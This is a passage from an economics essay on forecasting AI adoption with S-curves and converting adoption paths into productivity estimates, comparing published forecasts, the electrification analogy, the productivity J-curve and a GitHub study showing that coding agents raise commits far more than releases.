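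In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) warns that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling. To compensate, Modis fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, one such forecast, of the number of American Nobel laureates, was 18% too low ten years later.

Modis also misjudged the internet. In *The end of the internet rush* (2005), Modis argued that growth in the share of people online was slowing everywhere, at 68% in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. Modis concluded that the boom years were over and that significant growth in the rest of the world was a couple of decades away. By the end of 2018 more than half the world was online, which would require over 40% of people outside the United States and Europe to be online even if every American and European was. The forecast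 was much closer for the United States, where Our World in Data puts use at 76% in 2016. Modis could learn very little from a mature market about places where adoption had barely begun.

### When the product changes, so does the ceiling

Modis trusts an S-curve only when a stable, well-defined product is competing for a limited market. Mobile phones did not meet that requirement. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* describes a Motorola forecast of 207,399 wireless phones in ten large American markets by 2000. The whole country had 109 million users that year, over 500 times as many, and the forecast's narrower coverage can't explain such a large gap. Motorola was forecasting demand for an expensive telephone that people would mostly use in cars, but by 2000 phones were cheap and fitted in a pocket.

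AI is changing faster than mobile phones did, and each improvement can move the ceiling. Suppose 10% of firms use AI, the ceiling is 20%, and b is 0.64. Growth is then

0.64 × 10 × (1 − 10/20) = 3.2 percentage points a year

which is the fastest this curve allows. If a better product doubles the ceiling to 40%, growth rises to 0.64 × 10 × (1 − 10/40) = 4.8 points a year, and the inflection point moves from 10% to 20%. AI goes from halfway along its curve to a quarter of the way along it without a single firm changing its behaviour.

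Recent Census figures seem to fit a moving ceiling better than a fixed one. The table averages the two-weekly results that Kent Applied lists under the "any business function" wording. Each average covers 12 weeks, the time the Census Bureau takes to survey its whole panel once.

| Surveys ending | Average use | Increase in points | Percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 – January 2026 | 17.9% | – | – |
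| February – April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 | 6% |
| May – early July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 | 10% |
| Late July – early October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 | 12% |

Percentage growth always falls on a logistic or Bass curve with a fixed ceiling, but here it doubled. There are only four averages, and the Bureau replaces its sample every year, which could account for part of the change. Still, more capable models arrived throughout this period, so a rising ceiling is a plausible explanation.

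### One label for many technologies

"AI" covers chatbots, coding agents and specialist systems such as factory vision software, and each has its own adoption curve. A single curve fitted to "AI use" would mostly track writing. Tabarrok reports that, among firms using generative AI last winter, 85% used it for writing or editing documents and email, 45% for summarising documents and 13% for coding. About 18% of firms used AI of any kind at the time, so at most 15% used it for writing and about 2% for coding.

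The combined figure can also hide the start of a new curve. If a firm that has used a chatbot since 2024 adds a coding agent in 2026, the adoption rate doesn't change because the firm already counted as a user. As chatbots approach their ceiling, the total could level off while agents spread quickly among the same firms. Executives expect a similar shift over the next three years, with less use of generative AI but more use of every other kind of AI that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks. They forecast the largest increases in robotics and in data processing with machine learning.

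Better data for separate curves is becoming available. Since August 2025, Bick and colleagues have asked workers about using generative AI for each of the ten most important tasks of their occupation. Forecasters could eventually fit one curve to drafting letters and another to analysing accounts.

A different mistake is to treat wide but shallow use as a sign that AI is almost mature. Executives' reports suggest that 78% of Americans work for firms that use AI. That figure counts firms however little they use it, just as a count of factories using electricity would have included one with a single electric lamp in its office. Tabarrok reports that 64% of the firms using AI changed nothing about the business in order to use it. Another 15% trained existing staff, 15% built new workflows, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills.

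### Early growth, rapid middle or approaching plateau

The best evidence that AI is early on the adoption curve comes from firms. Only a quarter of them use AI, and adoption was still accelerating when it reached about 22%. If the ceiling is fixed, a logistic curve, which is steepest at half its ceiling, puts it above 44%, and a Gompertz curve, which is steepest at 37% of its ceiling, puts it above 60%. AI use within firms is also limited, though it is growing. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 65% of firms whose workers used generative AI limited it to three or fewer kinds of task. In roughly one in ten AI-using firms, AI had taken over some of employees' tasks. Among those firms, the share saying it had taken over a large number rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

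Individuals look further along. About 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, and the ceiling can't exceed 100%, so a logistic curve must already be past that point at 62%. Use rose by about one percentage point a month between August 2024 and November 2025, and at almost the same pace over the following six months, which fits the middle of a curve. Business payments show a similar pattern. In 2025 Epoch AI fitted a simple S-curve to Ramp's data, adjusted to match the mix of American industries, and the curve rose from nearly 40% of businesses to about 80% by 2028. Ramp's own figure of 55.9% for September 2026 is roughly consistent with that path, though it covers only Ramp's customers.

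Some evidence supports the view that AI adoption will plateau. Executives expect only a net 4% of firms to start using AI within three years. The U.S. Census Bureau also found no significant change in AI use between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees, in the information sector, or in finance and insurance. Use stalled for those months even though only 40% of information businesses and 34% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, and AI firms might expect to find their best customers in these sectors.

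So far, growth has followed apparent plateaus in AI adoption. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which use by firms with at least 250 employees fell from about 14% to 12%, and Gizmodo reported that adoption at large companies had declined. Under the broader question, Willison finds that the rate for these firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% by October. Growth also resumed among firms with one to four employees, where fewer than 20% used AI in the spring but an average of 23.3% did across the six surveys to early October.

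The evidence therefore suggests that adoption by firms is in early growth and adoption by individuals is in the rapid middle of the curve, while the use of agents and the reorganisation of firms' work around AI are at the very beginning. The case for a general plateau is the weakest. However, growth in the share of individuals using AI will have to slow soon because few non-users will be left. That slowdown wouldn't by itself be evidence of a lack of new uses.

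### Whether AI has spread faster than the PC or the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared the spread of generative AI, the PC and the internet, counting from the first mass-market product of each. They found that generative AI had spread faster overall than the other two, but at work only about as fast as the PC. The table combines figures from the Harvard Gazette (2024) and NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*.

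| Technology | Any use | Use at work |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Nearly 40% after about two years | 28% after about two years |
| PC | 20% after three years | 25% after three years |
| Internet | 20% after two years | – |

Three years is the earliest point at which researchers could measure PC use, so its speed before then is unknown.

The choice of start date can change whether AI or the PC spread faster at work. Counting from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, generative AI took four years to reach 28% of workers, longer than the PC took to reach 25%. But if AI gets an earlier start date, the PC should too, and it took seven years counting from the Apple II of 1977. Epoch AI also considered starting from GPT-3 and concluded that this adds only about two years, which still leaves AI ahead of the historical trend. On that trend, extrapolated from household technologies such as microwaves,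 ChatGPT would have reached 10% of Americans after eight years and 30% after ten and a half. Measured by weekly users, it reached those levels in just under two years and about two and a half years.

Measuring how fast use rises between two levels avoids having to choose a start date. According to Census figures cited by Goldschlag, the share of employed adults using a computer at work rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 49.8% in 1997. The share of workers using generative AI rose from 28% in August 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. On logistic curves with a ceiling of 100%, the growth rate is about 0.42 a year for AI and 0.09 for computers, so AI has spread almost five times as fast. But AI has not clearly spread faster than social media, which went from 5% to over 40% of adults between 2005 and 2010, a growth rate of about 0.5 a year.

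The kind of use still matters. A worker in 1984 usually needed an employer to buy an expensive machine, but anyone with a phone or computer can try a free chatbot. In late 2024, Bick and colleagues estimated that generative AI assisted only 1% to 5% of all working hours. A fair comparison with electricity would also need to measure how heavily AI is used, since factory electrification is usually measured by the share of horsepower that was electric. That share rose from 9% in 1909 to 53% in 1929.

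AI has therefore spread faster than the PC or the internet in the number of people who use it at all, but this is unproven for the amount of work people do with it. Speed also doesn't indicate the stage of adoption. In the two-ceiling example, the curve that levels off at 20% is the faster of the two.

### Weighting several ceilings

A forecaster can fit a curve to each of several possible ceilings and weight the curves, rather than choose one ceiling. The example below uses three curves, weighted by judgement, to forecast the share of US firms that used AI in the past two weeks, under the "any business function" wording. All three curves pass through the first and last of the 12-week averages, 17.9% and 23.3%.

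| Ceiling | What it assumes | Weight | Late August 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | AI remains a tool for large and office-based firms | 10% | 29% | 34% |
| 60% | Most firms with regular paperwork use it | 45% | 32% | 49% |
| 90% | AI becomes as ordinary as email | 45% | 33% | 58% |

The weighted average for the end of 2029 is about 52%. The lowest ceiling gets little weight because more than 40% of firms with at least 250 employees already use AI, and overall adoption was still accelerating in October 2026. It keeps some weight because most firms are tiny and many, such as small shops and building contractors, may find little use for AI. In May 2026, only about 14% of retailers used it.

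The forecaster should decide in advance what would change the weights. Suppose the forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This is far larger than the sampling error, to allow for the change of wording in October 2026 and the recent acceleration, which none of the three curves captures. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability of the new observation under its ceiling, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

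If use in late August 2027 is 29%, the weight on the 35% ceiling rises from 10% to about 30%, and the weight on the 90% ceiling falls from 45% to about 22%. If use is 33%, the weight on the 35% ceiling falls to about 2%. The weights on the other two ceilings would hardly change relative to each other, because their curves would still be less than one percentage point apart. A year later, the curves would be about 3.5 points apart.

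Other evidence can distinguish between the higher ceilings sooner. The Census Bureau's AI supplement asks firms why they don't use AI. The ceiling is probably closer to 60% if non-users mostly say that AI has no application in their business, but 90% becomes more likely if they mention cost or lack of knowledge. Rapid growth among retailers would also make 90% more likely. The most useful early signal of a turning point is the share of firms that expect to use AI within six months. Goldschlag found that this share began to climb faster in August 2024, about six months before actual use did.

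The ceilings need revising when the products change. A forecast for 2029 should use the ceiling for the AI systems firms will be able to buy that year, so a forecaster who expects rapid gains in capability should put more weight on a 90% ceiling than one who expects little change.

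## Turning an assumed stage into an economic forecast

AI raises productivity when people use it for tasks that it makes cheaper. To forecast the gain, economists estimate how much of the economy consists of such tasks, how much AI saves on each, and how quickly people start using it for them:

yearly gain ≈ share of tasks affected × saving per task × yearly change in adoption

The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity by that saving multiplied by the part's share of GDP.

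Most later forecasts build on Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an experiment with translators, lists his main inputs: AI could affect 19.9% of tasks and save 27% of the labour cost of each, and labour makes up 57% of total cost. AI would therefore save about 15% of the total cost of each affected task (0.27 × 0.57), and using it for all of them would raise productivity by about 3% (0.2 × 0.15).

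If adoption rises by ten percentage points in a year, productivity grows by an extra 0.3 percentage points that year. If adoption then stays level, output remains higher but AI adds nothing more to growth. A growth forecast therefore depends on how much adoption is still to come.

### One set of savings, two stages

The example below uses the 3% figure with two of the curves fitted earlier to Census data, with ceilings of 35% and 90% of firms. Both start from the 23.3% of firms that used AI in late summer 2026, so adoption is already two-thirds complete on the lower curve and about a quarter complete on the higher one. For simplicity, the example assumes that all firms are the same size and use AI for every affected task as soon as they adopt it.

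| Years from late August 2026 | Adoption, 35% ceiling | Gain that year (points) | Adoption, 90% ceiling | Gain that year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 0.18 | 33% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.10 | 44% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.04 | 55% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.01 | 73% | 0.24 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.00 | 88% | 0.03 |
| All ten years | | 0.35 | | 1.95 |

The two forecasts barely differ in the first year, but the assumed stage changes the ten-year gain by a factor of more than five. With the earlier weights on the three ceilings (10% on the 35% ceiling, 45% on 60%, and 45% on 90%), the expected gain is about 1.4%.

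The forecasts depend heavily on the assumption that firms use AI for every affected task. Suppose instead that they use it for a quarter of those tasks today and three-quarters in ten years. The gain on the lower curve rises to 0.6%, because firms already using AI find more uses for it even after the number of firms using it levels off. The gain on the higher curve is 1.8%, so the two forecasts now differ by a factor of three.

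The two forecasts in the table differ by an average of 0.16 points of productivity growth a year, enough to change the US federal deficit by nearly $500 billion over ten years. This estimate is based on Congressional Budget Office figures cited in CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. By those figures, a lasting change of 0.1 points in productivity growth moves the deficit by about $300 billion over the same period.

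### How published forecasts treat adoption

Forecasters report two kinds of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that remains after accounting for labour and capital, such as machines and buildings. A technology usually raises labour productivity more than TFP, because firms also invest in response. In the OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024), a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year corresponds to a labour productivity gain of 0.4 to 0.9 points.

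Acemoglu assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of the exposed tasks within ten years, rather than using an adoption curve. This gives 3% × 0.23 ≈ 0.7%. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, so it is weak evidence about language models. It also measures where automation is profitable, which can differ from where firms have adopted it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that Acemoglu expects even smaller gains on harder tasks, and that most measurements of savings come from tasks that are fairly easy for AI.

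The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, bases its forecast on an explicit adoption curve. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) combined the adoption paths of PCs, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones at work and extended the result to 35 years after launch. With this curve, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The boost to growth then fades as fewer tasks remain for AI to take on. TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, and nearly 3% higher by 2055.

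*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) uses three scenarios, in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity, at the pace of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. It counts only firms that use AI regularly in core business functions. Projected adoption by 2034 is between 30% and about 60% in the United States, Canada, the UK and Germany, and between 15% and 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

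The newest official US projection is from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress. Its February 2026 baseline was the first to include an adjustment for AI. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* puts the adjustment at 0.1 percentage points of extra total factor productivity growth a year, and Fortune reported that output would be 1% higher by 2036 than without AI. CBO's summary (2026) attributes faster productivity growth to wider adoption of generative AI but gives no adoption curve.

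| Forecast | Adoption assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 23% of exposed tasks within ten years | TFP 0.7% higher after ten years |
| Arnon | Average path of four digital technologies | TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, slow, US | Electricity; about 30% of firms by 2034 | Labour productivity growth 0.4 points higher a year |
| Filippucci and colleagues, fast, US | Mobile phones; about 60% of firms by 2034 | Labour productivity growth 1.3 points higher a year |
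| CBO | Wider adoption, no curve given | TFP growth 0.1 points higher a year |

### How much of the disagreement comes from adoption

Differences in adoption explain most of the range within the G7 forecast. If US firms started at about 5%, roughly the Census rate in early 2024, adoption rises by 25 points in the slow scenario and 55 in the fast one. The fast scenario's increase in adoption is 2.2 times as large and its productivity gain is 3.25 times as large, so adoption accounts for about two-thirds of the difference on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from capabilities, because the two faster scenarios also assume that additional software lets AI help with more tasks.

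Adoption explains much less of the gap between the G7 forecast and Acemoglu's. In the slow scenario, AI adds 0.4 points a year to labour productivity growth, which is about 0.25 points of TFP, or 2.5% over ten years. That is more than three times Acemoglu's gain, even though adoption rises by about 25 points, close to his 23%. One reason is that Filippucci and colleagues use an average saving of 30% and apply it to capital as well as labour, since a faster task also uses a computer and an office for less time. Their saving per task is therefore about twice Acemoglu's 15%.

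Arnon and Acemoglu differ mainly over which tasks count as exposed. They use the same classification of tasks, but Arnon includes tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of, and Acemoglu doesn't. Arnon also gives more weight to tasks that AI could almost complete. Together these choices raise the exposed share of the economy from 20% to 40%. Doubling Acemoglu's result gives 1.4%, almost exactly Arnon's figure for 2035. Arnon's slower adoption path lowers the forecast, but growth in savings and in the share of exposed work roughly offsets this.

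With Acemoglu's figure for savings, CBO's forecast that AI will add 0.1 points a year requires adoption to rise by about 3.3 percentage points a year, so AI would spread to a third of exposed tasks in a decade. CBO may have used other inputs, but by this calculation its forecast is at the cautious end.

Some forecasts leave out adoption. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a follow-up to the translation study covering consulting, data analysis and management, found that each year of progress in frontier models cut the time to complete a task by 8%. Extending that trend for ten years gives an average productivity gain of 175%, and the paper multiplies 19.9% × 175.1% × 57% to get about 20%. This assumes people use AI for every exposed task. Multiplying by Acemoglu's 23% would reduce the result to 4.6%. The calculation also uses the productivity gain where the formula needs a saving,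 and a 175% rise in productivity cuts the time for a task by only 64%. With 64% in place of 175.1%, full adoption would lower costs by about 7%.

A forecaster who wants to update one of these adoption paths should check what it measures. In the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, 45% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs. The earlier technologies in Arnon's comparison took about a decade to reach 40% to 50%. Moving the whole forecast six years earlier would put the peak gain in 2026, but it would confuse the number of users with the share of tasks. The Census Bureau's figure for firms using AI, 23.3%, also needs caution. It is already more than three-quarters of the slow G7 scenario's level for 2034, but it includes firms that use AI only for the occasional email.

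### Why factories gained little from electricity at first

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why electricity took about 40 years to have a large effect on US manufacturing productivity. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners packed machines close to the shafts, often on several floors. Many of the first factories to use electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. They saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

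The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This usually required a new factory, and it made little sense to scrap an old one that still worked. Engineers and managers also had to learn to design the new plants. David found that growth in electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

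The saving per task in the productivity formula was small when factories first adopted electricity and grew after they reorganised. A forecast that multiplies today's savings by future adoption would leave out that growth. Applying the savings of reorganised firms to every new user would put the gains too early. Most firms using AI appear to be at the earlier stage, since 64% of them made no changes to their business to use it.

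### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can even make productivity appear to fall, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Official statistics count a new factory as output. But when a company's staff spend months redesigning procedures, cleaning up records and learning a new system, the statistics count their hours and leave out most of what they produce. Measured productivity dips, then rises once the new procedures start to increase output, which gives the curve its J shape.

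A simplified version of the effect is

measured yearly gain ≈ true yearly gain − yearly rise in unmeasured investment

with investment as a percentage of output. In the example with a 90% ceiling, the true gain in the first year is 0.28 points. If unmeasured investment in AI rises from 0.5% to 1% of output that year, measured productivity falls by about 0.2 points. If the investment then stays at 1%, the drag on growth disappears, and when it drops back to 0.5%, measured growth gets a temporary boost of half a point. Growth can look too high at that later stage for another reason, which is that the new procedures raise output but the statistics don't count them as capital.

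Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting unmeasured investments connected with computer hardware and software would put US TFP 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, thinks some firms are now on the falling part of the curve. In a July 2026 interview with the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, he divided firms into three groups. Some have put many staff hours into finding uses for AI without yet producing more. Most haven't used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. He expects US labour productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, but not to reach the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

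US labour productivity growth has already risen, from 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4% since 2022, but AI probably explains little of this. CSIS tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries had sped up by 2024. The number of workers an industry had kept on during the pandemic was a better predictor of slower growth in hours worked, which suggests that firms were shedding staff they no longer needed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also judges AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far.

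These findings are consistent with both an early stage of adoption and a technology that will never save much. If the 23.3% of firms using AI apply it to a quarter of the affected tasks, the 3% formula gives a total gain of 0.17%, too little to stand out in national data. The J-curve could hide some additional gains, but it is a weak explanation for firms that have made no changes, because they have no large hidden investment that could produce gains later.

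### Decades of diffusion, or agents that speed it up

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products. Capabilities can improve quickly while products spread slowly, because people, companies and laws have to change. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations also need evidence from real use before they trust a system, and collecting it takes time however well the system does on benchmarks.

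The opposing view is that AI agents can do much of the adapting themselves. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted agents that would work like remote employees. A company that hires a remote employee provides a laptop, access to documents and a manager, but doesn't redesign its office. A sufficiently capable agent could likewise use the company's existing software, ask colleagues when something is unclear, and write the code that connects old systems. Aschenbrenner thought companies might therefore wait for such agents instead of struggling to integrate weaker models, and that the economic effect could arrive quite suddenly.

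This argument is strongest for delays caused by technical work. Factory owners had to wait for new buildings, whereas an agent can start work on existing computers and improve whenever its developer releases a new model. The argument is weaker when the delay comes from a regulator, a court, a customer who wants a person to be responsible, or a manager who has to check the work.

### More code, but few more releases

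Software is a good test of the two views because developers adopted AI early and can hand whole tasks to agents. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

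| Output per developer | With all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. A forecaster who used commits to measure software output would overestimate the gain sixfold.

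Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To illustrate, suppose code and human review contribute equally to finished software, and both start at 1. With this elasticity,

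finished software = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × review^−3)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, since nobody has time to review the rest.

The number of new apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps don't attract even a modest audience. They may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

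So far this supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than Aschenbrenner. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so the percentage increase in releases was a little over a quarter of the increase in commits. With agents added, it was a sixth. Agents increased releases, but they increased coding much more, and work accumulated at the stages done by humans.

The study has important gaps, though. It doesn't cover most software that companies write for their own use, where a small program could save many hours without appearing in an app store, and it can measure quality only indirectly. The result would also change if agents became reliable enough for developers to skip most reviews, or if companies let agents handle releases. A forecaster should therefore track how long human review takes and how much of it companies still require, as well as how much code AI writes.

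### Combining speed with capability

The dispute over agents matters for both the size and the timing of the gain, because an agent that could work like an employee would help with more tasks and save more on each. The table compares the 3% long-run gain used above with a hypothetical 25% gain, based on agents affecting half of all tasks and halving the cost of those tasks. For each, it shows the average yearly gain while adoption rises from 10% to 90% of the affected tasks.

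| Long-run gain | Adoption takes 30 years | Adoption takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (current savings) | 0.08 points | 0.48 points |
| 25% (capable agents) | 0.67 points | 4 points |

The lower row is only a rough guide because Hulten's theorem applies to small savings. All four figures also leave out new products and faster research, omissions that Arnon lists as limitations of the Penn Wharton forecast too. Faster research could raise growth well above these levels, though the steps that AI can't speed up would limit it, as human review limits software.

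The four cases aren't equally likely. Tools that need constant checking would probably not spread within five years, so the 0.48-point case is less plausible than the 0.08-point one. Highly capable agents would remove some of the technical delays, so adoption in the lower row is less likely to take the full 30 years. But reaching 4 points a year would require companies and regulators to let agents take over much of the checking within five years.
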